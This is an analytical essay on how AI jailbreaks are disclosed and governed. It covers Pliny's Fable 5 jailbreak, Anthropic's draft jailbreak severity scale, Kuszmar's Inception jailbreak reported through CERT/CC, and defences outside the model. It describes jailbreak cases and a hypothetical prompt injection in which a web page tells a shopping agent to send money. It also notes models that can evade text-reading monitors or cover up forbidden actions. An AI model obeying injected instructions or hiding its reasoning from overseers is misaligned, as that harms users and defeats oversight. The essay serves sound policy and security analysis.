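That worked because Anthropic chose to publish the finding and AISI is a government body that people tend to believe. An anonymous hacker with screenshots is in a weaker position. When Pliny announced the Fable 5 jailbreak, Anthropic told SecurityWeek that it wasn't a real jailbreak, and outsiders couldn't tell from the screenshots who was right. The vendors Schneier described had dismissed unpublished flaws as theoretical in much the same way. Publishing a working prompt settles such disputes because anyone can try it.

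A trusted third party could also end it by testing the prompt privately and publishing the result. CNAS wants the US government to do this. Under its proposal, CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, and the National Security Agency would receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce the jailbreaks, try them on other companies' models and rate the risk. They would also authorise public disclosure in whatever way they thought safest. The testing is sensible, but the arrangement would be bad for researchers if the same officials could withhold a finding indefinitely, which the NSA might want to do because it has its own uses for secret flaws.

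### Anthropic's severity scale

Software flaws have had a standard severity score, from 0 to 10, for about two decades, but jailbreaks had no equivalent, which is one reason officials and Anthropic could disagree so badly about Fable 5. In early July 2026, after the model's return, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It uses four scores to place a jailbreak on a level from CJS-0, "informational", to CJS-4, "critical", and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

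| Axis | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have |
| Breadth | How many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and AI skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique |

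Anthropic adds the four scores to get a provisional level. Its staff can raise that level if it seems too low for the danger, for instance when no fix is likely soon, but they can't lower it.

Suppose a researcher spends months finding a jailbreak and reports it confidentially to Anthropic. The jailbreak scores 0 for discoverability, but gets the maximum if the researcher then posts it on X. The model hasn't changed and neither have the other three scores, since ease of weaponization already assumes that the attacker has the technique. Publication therefore raises the total, possibly by enough to move the jailbreak up a level. The increase is smaller for a jailbreak that is easier to find, and a technique so obvious that it might as well be public gets the maximum discoverability score from the start.

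But a jailbreak with zero capability gain scores CJS-0 whether or not it is published. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, before other tools could, would have been serious, but today it would score CJS-0 because every scanner detects the flaw.

Pliny's own defence is that publishing jailbreaks doesn't make the world more dangerous. If Anthropic was right that Pliny's Fable 5 screenshots contained only general public information, then the cyber part of that jailbreak belongs at or near the bottom of Anthropic's own scale, and posting it did little harm. But Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports that one of Anthropic's examples of a CJS-4, at the high end of the scale, is a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across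 many offensive tasks, which is a fair description of what Pliny claims to produce. The same post could be at either end of the scale, depending on whether the answers are useful to an attacker.

Pliny can't easily argue that published jailbreaks give attackers no new capability, either, because they describe their work as "danger research" and take credit for an early warning about AI agents carrying out attacks. A jailbreak that reveals a dangerous ability the public urgently needs to know about is probably useful to attackers as well, so the safest jailbreaks to publish are those that reveal the least.

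The Log4Shell example suggests a way to time publication. A jailbreak should give attackers less extra capability as open-weight models catch up, which in hacking has lately taken months. A researcher could wait that long and then publish with little added risk, even without a fix. But the technique might also work on the developer's next model, which would be further ahead of the open-weight models.

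The scale is a limited guide to publishing because it covers only hacking, so it has no score for a meth recipe or a biological weapon. It also measures what publication gives attackers but leaves out any benefit from a faster fix or a better-informed public. CNAS's own proposed scale has a similar axis, called diffusion, but it usefully separates publishing a technique from publishing a ready-made prompt. AISI published a technique in February 2026, when it released a paper on a new automated attack method. CNAS thinks the method began an era of easier jailbreak discovery, so Pliny isn't the only one whose publications help attackers.

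Anthropic is not concerned about the extraction of Claude's system prompt. The company excludes extraction techniques from the scale, does not intend to prevent them, and publishes its system prompts itself. Pliny's Claritas collection therefore needs no defence on safety grounds, at least for Claude.

### The jailbreak Pliny held back

On 24 July 2026 Pliny, who is famous for posting prompts on launch day, announced that they had a universal jailbreak and would withhold it for a "responsible disclosure period". They feared that publishing it would lead to more bans on models, six weeks after the US government's export controls had taken Fable 5 offline. They still doubted the usual argument for waiting, that publication would make the world more dangerous.

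Schneier's 2007 argument was that publishing a flaw would embarrass the vendor into fixing it. It doesn't account for the possibility that a government might make the vendor withdraw the product from everyone, which few people considered at the time. For Pliny, who wants people to have more access to these models, a ban is about the worst possible result. So although the decision was a departure from Pliny's usual practice, it was consistent with their values.

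Fear of bans gave Pliny a reason to delay publication, which is what supporters of coordinated disclosure want. But the same fear might lead a researcher not to report a jailbreak at all, in case the report reached officials. The Amazon researchers' report led to the shutdown even though they hadn't posted their technique on social media.

By then Anthropic had opened a programme for reporting possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform where outside hackers report flaws to companies. Ordinary security work with the model is still difficult, because Anthropic's classifiers are designed to block penetration testing, red-teaming and bug-bounty work until the company has better ways to give access only to people it trusts. A legitimate tester without special access may therefore need a jailbreak to do their job.

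### The jailbreak that Anthropic marked "resolved"

The researcher David Kuszmar reported two jailbreaks through the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), as critics of Pliny recommend. The first affected ChatGPT, and the second, called Inception, worked on services from eight companies with almost the same wording. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) covers Inception and a jailbreak from another researcher. CERT/CC rated both as low severity on their own, but thought the number of affected services increased the risk.

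CERT/CC notified Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Mistral on 6 March 2025 and published on 25 April, 50 days later. Meta got 38 days' notice and X only 17. In the published note, CERT/CC credits various vendors with sending statements and changing their services, but the note's list of vendor responses contains a statement only from DeepSeek. DeepSeek replied that this was a traditional jailbreak and not an "architectural-level vulnerability", and promised to keep improving its protections.

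In July 2026 Kuszmar described his findings in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. His article, *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* (2026), called for slower deployment, more transparency and large-scale research into the safety of language models. According to *Anthropic* (2026), an article bylined "newsbot" on the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr, he had found seven jailbreaks, two of which worked on Claude, and Anthropic marked both as "resolved" after he reported them. A few days before Anthropic's stock market launch in November 2026, he tried Inception again and found that the same prompts still worked. He says the company didn't answer his emails about it.

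This is one man's test, reported second-hand, and "resolved" may only have meant that somebody closed the ticket. Anthropic might also consider some of the output in his tests, such as recipes for petrol bombs, too easily available to matter. Even so, about 20 months had passed since CERT/CC first notified the company. If the account is right, Anthropic either failed to fix the jailbreak or decided not to, and told the person who reported it that the matter was settled. Schneier complained about this kind of treatment in 2007.

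Going public doesn't guarantee a fix either. Two researchers at Ben-Gurion University, Rokach and Fire, found a universal jailbreak that worked on several leading chatbots and told the companies about it. Tech.co's *Study: Most AI Chatbots Easily Tricked Into Providing "Dangerous" Responses* reports that they called the companies' responses "often inadequate", and that many models were still vulnerable seven months after the discovery, although the original findings were already online. By contrast, OpenAI patched at least the original wording of Pliny's GPT-4o prompt soon after it spread on X.

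Three cases are too few to prove much, but they suggest that companies respond to embarrassment more reliably than to reports. This is the best evidence for Pliny's approach. It supports publicly announcing a jailbreak and setting a deadline, while giving the prompt first to the developer and an independent tester, but not posting a working prompt on launch day, before anyone knows what an attacker could do with it.

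## What would govern AI capability instead

Pliny has said much less about what should replace guardrails than about what is wrong with them. Most of the proposals come from a few minutes of the Latent Space interview he gave with John V. Between them, the two want safety work to happen in the physical world, companies to fix the software around a model before retraining it, researchers to study how models work inside, and everyone to share data about attacks. They propose no laws or budgets, and they don't say which dangers each measure is supposed to cover.

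### Controlling materials instead of information

Pliny told Latent Space that safety belongs on the "meat space level", and that the word "safety" has "kinda become dirty" because people try to achieve it inside the model. Their example is the legal limit on buying pseudoephedrine, an ingredient in meth. A recipe is useless without ingredients, so the limit can stop a would-be cook whether the recipe came from a chatbot, an open-weight model or a library book.

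The example is less encouraging than it sounds. Federal limits on pseudoephedrine sales in the United States date from 2006. Small home labs eventually became much rarer, but traffickers in Mexico supplied the market instead, and later mostly switched to a method that doesn't need pseudoephedrine. This is very close to Pliny's complaint that guardrails stop amateurs while professionals find a way around them.

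Physical controls suit biology fairly well. Companies that make DNA to order can check what customers request, and a laboratory is hard to set up at home. Hacking has no ingredient to restrict, as pseudoephedrine is restricted, because an attacker needs only a computer and a connection. The closest thing to a physical control is a better-defended target, such as a hospital with patched software and working backups. Pliny hasn't explained what meatspace safety would mean for hacking, even though the US government took Fable 5 offline over concerns about hacking.

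### What a model can't know

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had already made a more careful version of the argument in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They argue that whether an answer is dangerous usually depends on facts the model doesn't have. A phishing email might tell someone to click a link before a deadline, as plenty of honest emails do. The harm comes from the linked page, which the model isn't shown. To reliably refuse to write phishing emails, a model would therefore have to refuse legitimate emails too.

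They make the same point about bioterrorism. Most of the questions a bioterrorist would ask are ordinary questions about biology, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering questions to guarantee that it gave no help. This argument doesn't depend on jailbreaks, because even a model that nobody could jailbreak would still write the email.

Pliny illustrated the same problem well on Latent Space, comparing a group of AI agents to the builders of a pyramid with something malicious hidden inside. Each builder makes one innocent-looking piece, so none has a reason to object.

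Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse placed where attackers use a model's output. For phishing, that means email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses. They still see some use in work on the model, and they make exceptions for output that is harmful however it is used, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material. They also accept blanket refusals when the drawbacks are small. A model has no information about whether the person in a requested nude image has consented, so a developer can reasonably block all nudes, but blocking all emails to prevent phishing would be absurd.

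That last concession gives a better test than whether safety is a property of the model. A guardrail makes sense when few legitimate users want what it blocks. Cullen O'Keefe's reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), similarly concludes that some measures belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that ruling out either entirely is unhelpful. The two papers are closer than their titles suggest. Pliny, who sees little point in guardrails at all, takes a more extreme position than either.

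Narayanan and Kapoor would also change what red teams do. They think someone can always misuse a model, so red teams should find out what attackers are newly able to do and warn the people who have to defend against it. They want outsiders to lead this work, because a developer that builds a powerful attack with its own model has to admit it is selling something dangerous. This supports independent researchers like Pliny, but it makes the launch-day jailbreak look rather pointless, since showing again that a model can be broken doesn't help defenders prepare. Pliny's warning about groups of agents was much more useful by this standard.

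The big problem with defences outside the model is that they take a long time to build. By Narayanan and Kapoor's own account, email scanners and address lists have been around for a couple of decades and have "gradually gotten pretty good". Open-weight models have been catching up in hacking within months. That isn't enough time for a hospital to replace its old equipment, let alone for a country to rebuild its public health system.

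Narayanan and Kapoor's later essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), offers a partial answer. They argue that new technology spreads only as fast as people and institutions change, and that governments should use the time to build resilience instead of trying to keep powerful models in a few hands. This is plausible for the economy as a whole but less reassuring about crime, where slow adoption may hurt defenders more than attackers. A hacker can start using a new model on the day it comes out, while a hospital is still waiting for budget approval.

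Some defences are worth building even if AI never helps a terrorist. A reader who commented on the 2024 essay gave the examples of better ventilation in buildings and preparation for pandemics, which would also help against natural viruses. Pliny hasn't said who should pay for such defences. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that defences of this kind "impose a great cost on the rest of society", and think developers have a moral duty to bear part of it, but they know of no legal tool that would make them.

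### Fixing the system around the model

Pliny is more specific about the system layer, the software around a model, including its tools, permissions, data access and monitoring. They told Latent Space that their contract work is about things like stopping an AI agent that knows "your grandma's credit card information" from leaking it through a hole in the system, and never about a model's personality. When they find such a hole, they recommend fixing the system layer first and the model's training second.

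Enforcing limits outside the model is sound engineering. Suppose an agent does someone's shopping, and a criminal hides instructions on a web page telling any agent that reads it to send money. The developer can train the model to ignore such instructions, or keep the card number away from the model and have a separate payment program enforce a spending limit.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals try this 10,000 times, one in every 100 attempts succeeds, and each success costs the victim $5,000. The total loss is $500,000. Training that makes attempts succeed a tenth as often cuts the loss to $50,000. A spending limit of $50, with no extra training, cuts it to $5,000. If someone then discovers a trick that works every time, the loss rises to $50 million with training alone and to $500,000 with the limit, because the limit applies whatever the model does.

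Limiting what an agent can do makes it less useful. On Latent Space, John V recalled someone at Nvidia saying that the more useful results people get from an AI system, the more ways there are to attack it. An agent that answers email has to be able to read it, and nobody can write a permission that allows only sensible replies.

The credit card example also involves an innocent user and an outside attacker. When the user is the attacker and wants information, limiting the agent's access to the user's own files protects nobody. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine controls the whole system layer and can grant the model any permission. Permissions on the victim's side still help. A company that gives each employee access to only the files they need limits the damage from any intruder, whichever model the intruder uses.

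Pliny's line between guardrails and the system layer is also blurrier than they suggest. Pliny counts classifiers among the guardrails, but classifiers, like Anthropic's monitoring, sit outside the model, so an engineer could just as well call them a system-layer fix. In Anthropic's account of the Fable 5 jailbreak, Pliny got past the refusal training inside the model but not the classifiers around it. If that's right, it is decent evidence for Pliny's advice to work on the system first.

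Monitoring also supplies some of the context that a model lacks. Narayanan and Kapoor think that catching misuse afterwards is far easier than preventing it inside the model, because an analyst can look at hundreds of requests from one account together, which may reveal a plan that no single request shows. They suggest requiring anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor for misuse and report it. This requirement wouldn't cover people who run a model at home, and it would make companies keep records of what their customers type, which is awkward for a movement that cares about users' freedom.

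### Understanding models from the inside

Mechanistic interpretability means working out how a model produces its answers by studying the numbers inside it. When a Latent Space host asked whether the guests preferred it as an approach to safety, one answered "Absolutely". The transcript's speaker labels are unreliable and don't show which guest that was. The next remark, labeled as John V's, was that the field should go that way "instead of putting bubble wrap on everything". Neither guest said what anyone would do with that understanding.

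Researchers in the field have become more modest about this. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering of models to solving practical problems directly. Anthropic's team has made a similar change. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) says the team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of a model's mechanisms, but now favours work that could help with safety within about 18 months.

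Reading what a model writes is becoming a worse way to supervise it. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a monitor that reads only text may miss more. Tools that inspect the model's internal activity could catch some of what the text leaves out. Anthropic already uses such tools in monitoring, but Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

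These tools are most promising against a model that misbehaves on its own, for instance by covering up something it wasn't allowed to do. They are an odd replacement for guardrails. If a company could tell from internal activity that a model was about to explain how to make a nerve agent, it would surely use that to block the answer. This would be a better guardrail, and Pliny would presumably try to jailbreak it. For open-weight models, the same knowledge can help people remove the safeguards, since a refusal is easier to remove once someone has found where it comes from.

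### Sharing attack data

Pliny has pushed hardest for open data. They stayed out of the paid stage of Anthropic's 2025 challenge because the company wouldn't publish the participants' attempts. They told Latent Space that they had made open data a condition for a Pliny-themed track in HackAPrompt, a jailbreaking competition, and that the organisers published the dataset. They argue that "many hands make light work", since no company has enough researchers to explore everything a model can do.

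Pliny's demand is more moderate than the slogan "radical transparency" suggests. They said the data "can be on delay" and that it is fine to keep a dataset from a "direct enemy". They mostly object that even friendly researchers in the same country don't share data.

Anthropic now needs fewer people to find jailbreaks, at least in one field. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in February 2026 the company set a goal of finding jailbreaks of its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all its bug-bounty participants combined. It declared the goal met in October, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. Anthropic assessed its own result, and the comparison covered only its biological weapons classifiers. Still, if machines can replace hundreds of paid jailbreakers, a company like Anthropic depends less on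 volunteers than Pliny thought in 2025.

A small developer with no such system would still gain a lot from shared data. But to stop an attack, someone has to use that collection of jailbreaks to build a defence, usually by training a guardrail on it.

### Choosing who gets access

The developers' main alternative to giving everyone the same restricted model is to vet the users. Anthropic does this with Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards. Anthropic planned to offer it first through its Project Glasswing programme, in collaboration with the US government, according to the company's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). An earlier version, Mythos Preview, had gone to about 150 organisations from April, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). Anthropic has since widened access somewhat by inviting organisations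 working on cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for Mythos through verification programmes, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Vetting users supplies some of the context that Narayanan and Kapoor say a model lacks. A request to find a software flaw doesn't show whether the person asking is a defender, but a company can check who they are before giving them an account.

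The US government seemed to find this convincing in June 2026. Constantin (2026), in *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*, reported on 27 June that Commerce Secretary Lutnick had let trusted users return to Mythos 5, the less restricted model, while Fable 5 stayed offline. The public didn't get Fable 5 back until 1 July. For those few days, officials were more comfortable giving trusted users a weakly guarded model than giving the public a strongly guarded one.

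But vetting can't replace guardrails while a company sells the same model to the public. Only Fable's safeguards keep an ordinary customer from most of what Mythos can do, so a good enough jailbreak gets around the vetting too. Vetting also fails if an approved user is dishonest or loses control of an account, and it becomes less useful as open-weight models catch up.

Pliny has reasons to dislike the arrangement. They object that a few companies decide what more than a billion people may ask, and vetting lets the same companies decide who counts as trustworthy. It also favours identifiable organisations over anonymous hackers like Pliny. But Pliny has complained that good independent researchers can't get access to models without guardrails, and a verification programme open to individuals would partly solve that problem.

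Pliny has said little about regulation. When a Latent Space host mentioned that some politicians were using the fear of bomb instructions to argue for regulation, Pliny explained what a universal jailbreak is. Neither Pliny nor the other guest took a position on regulation or bans. The clearest sign of Pliny's view came in July 2026, when Pliny withheld a jailbreak for fear of causing more bans. Anthropic had just been subject to a ban when it published its June statement, but it still wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process. Pliny hasn't said whether they would accept a ban under any process.

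However, their favourite physical control is a form of restricted access. Americans have to show identification to buy pseudoephedrine, and the shop records the sale. Pliny can consistently support that and oppose vetting for AI if they think governments should be allowed to control materials but not information. That distinction works for a meth recipe, but it is much harder to apply to a model like Mythos, which can carry out parts of an attack as well as describe them.
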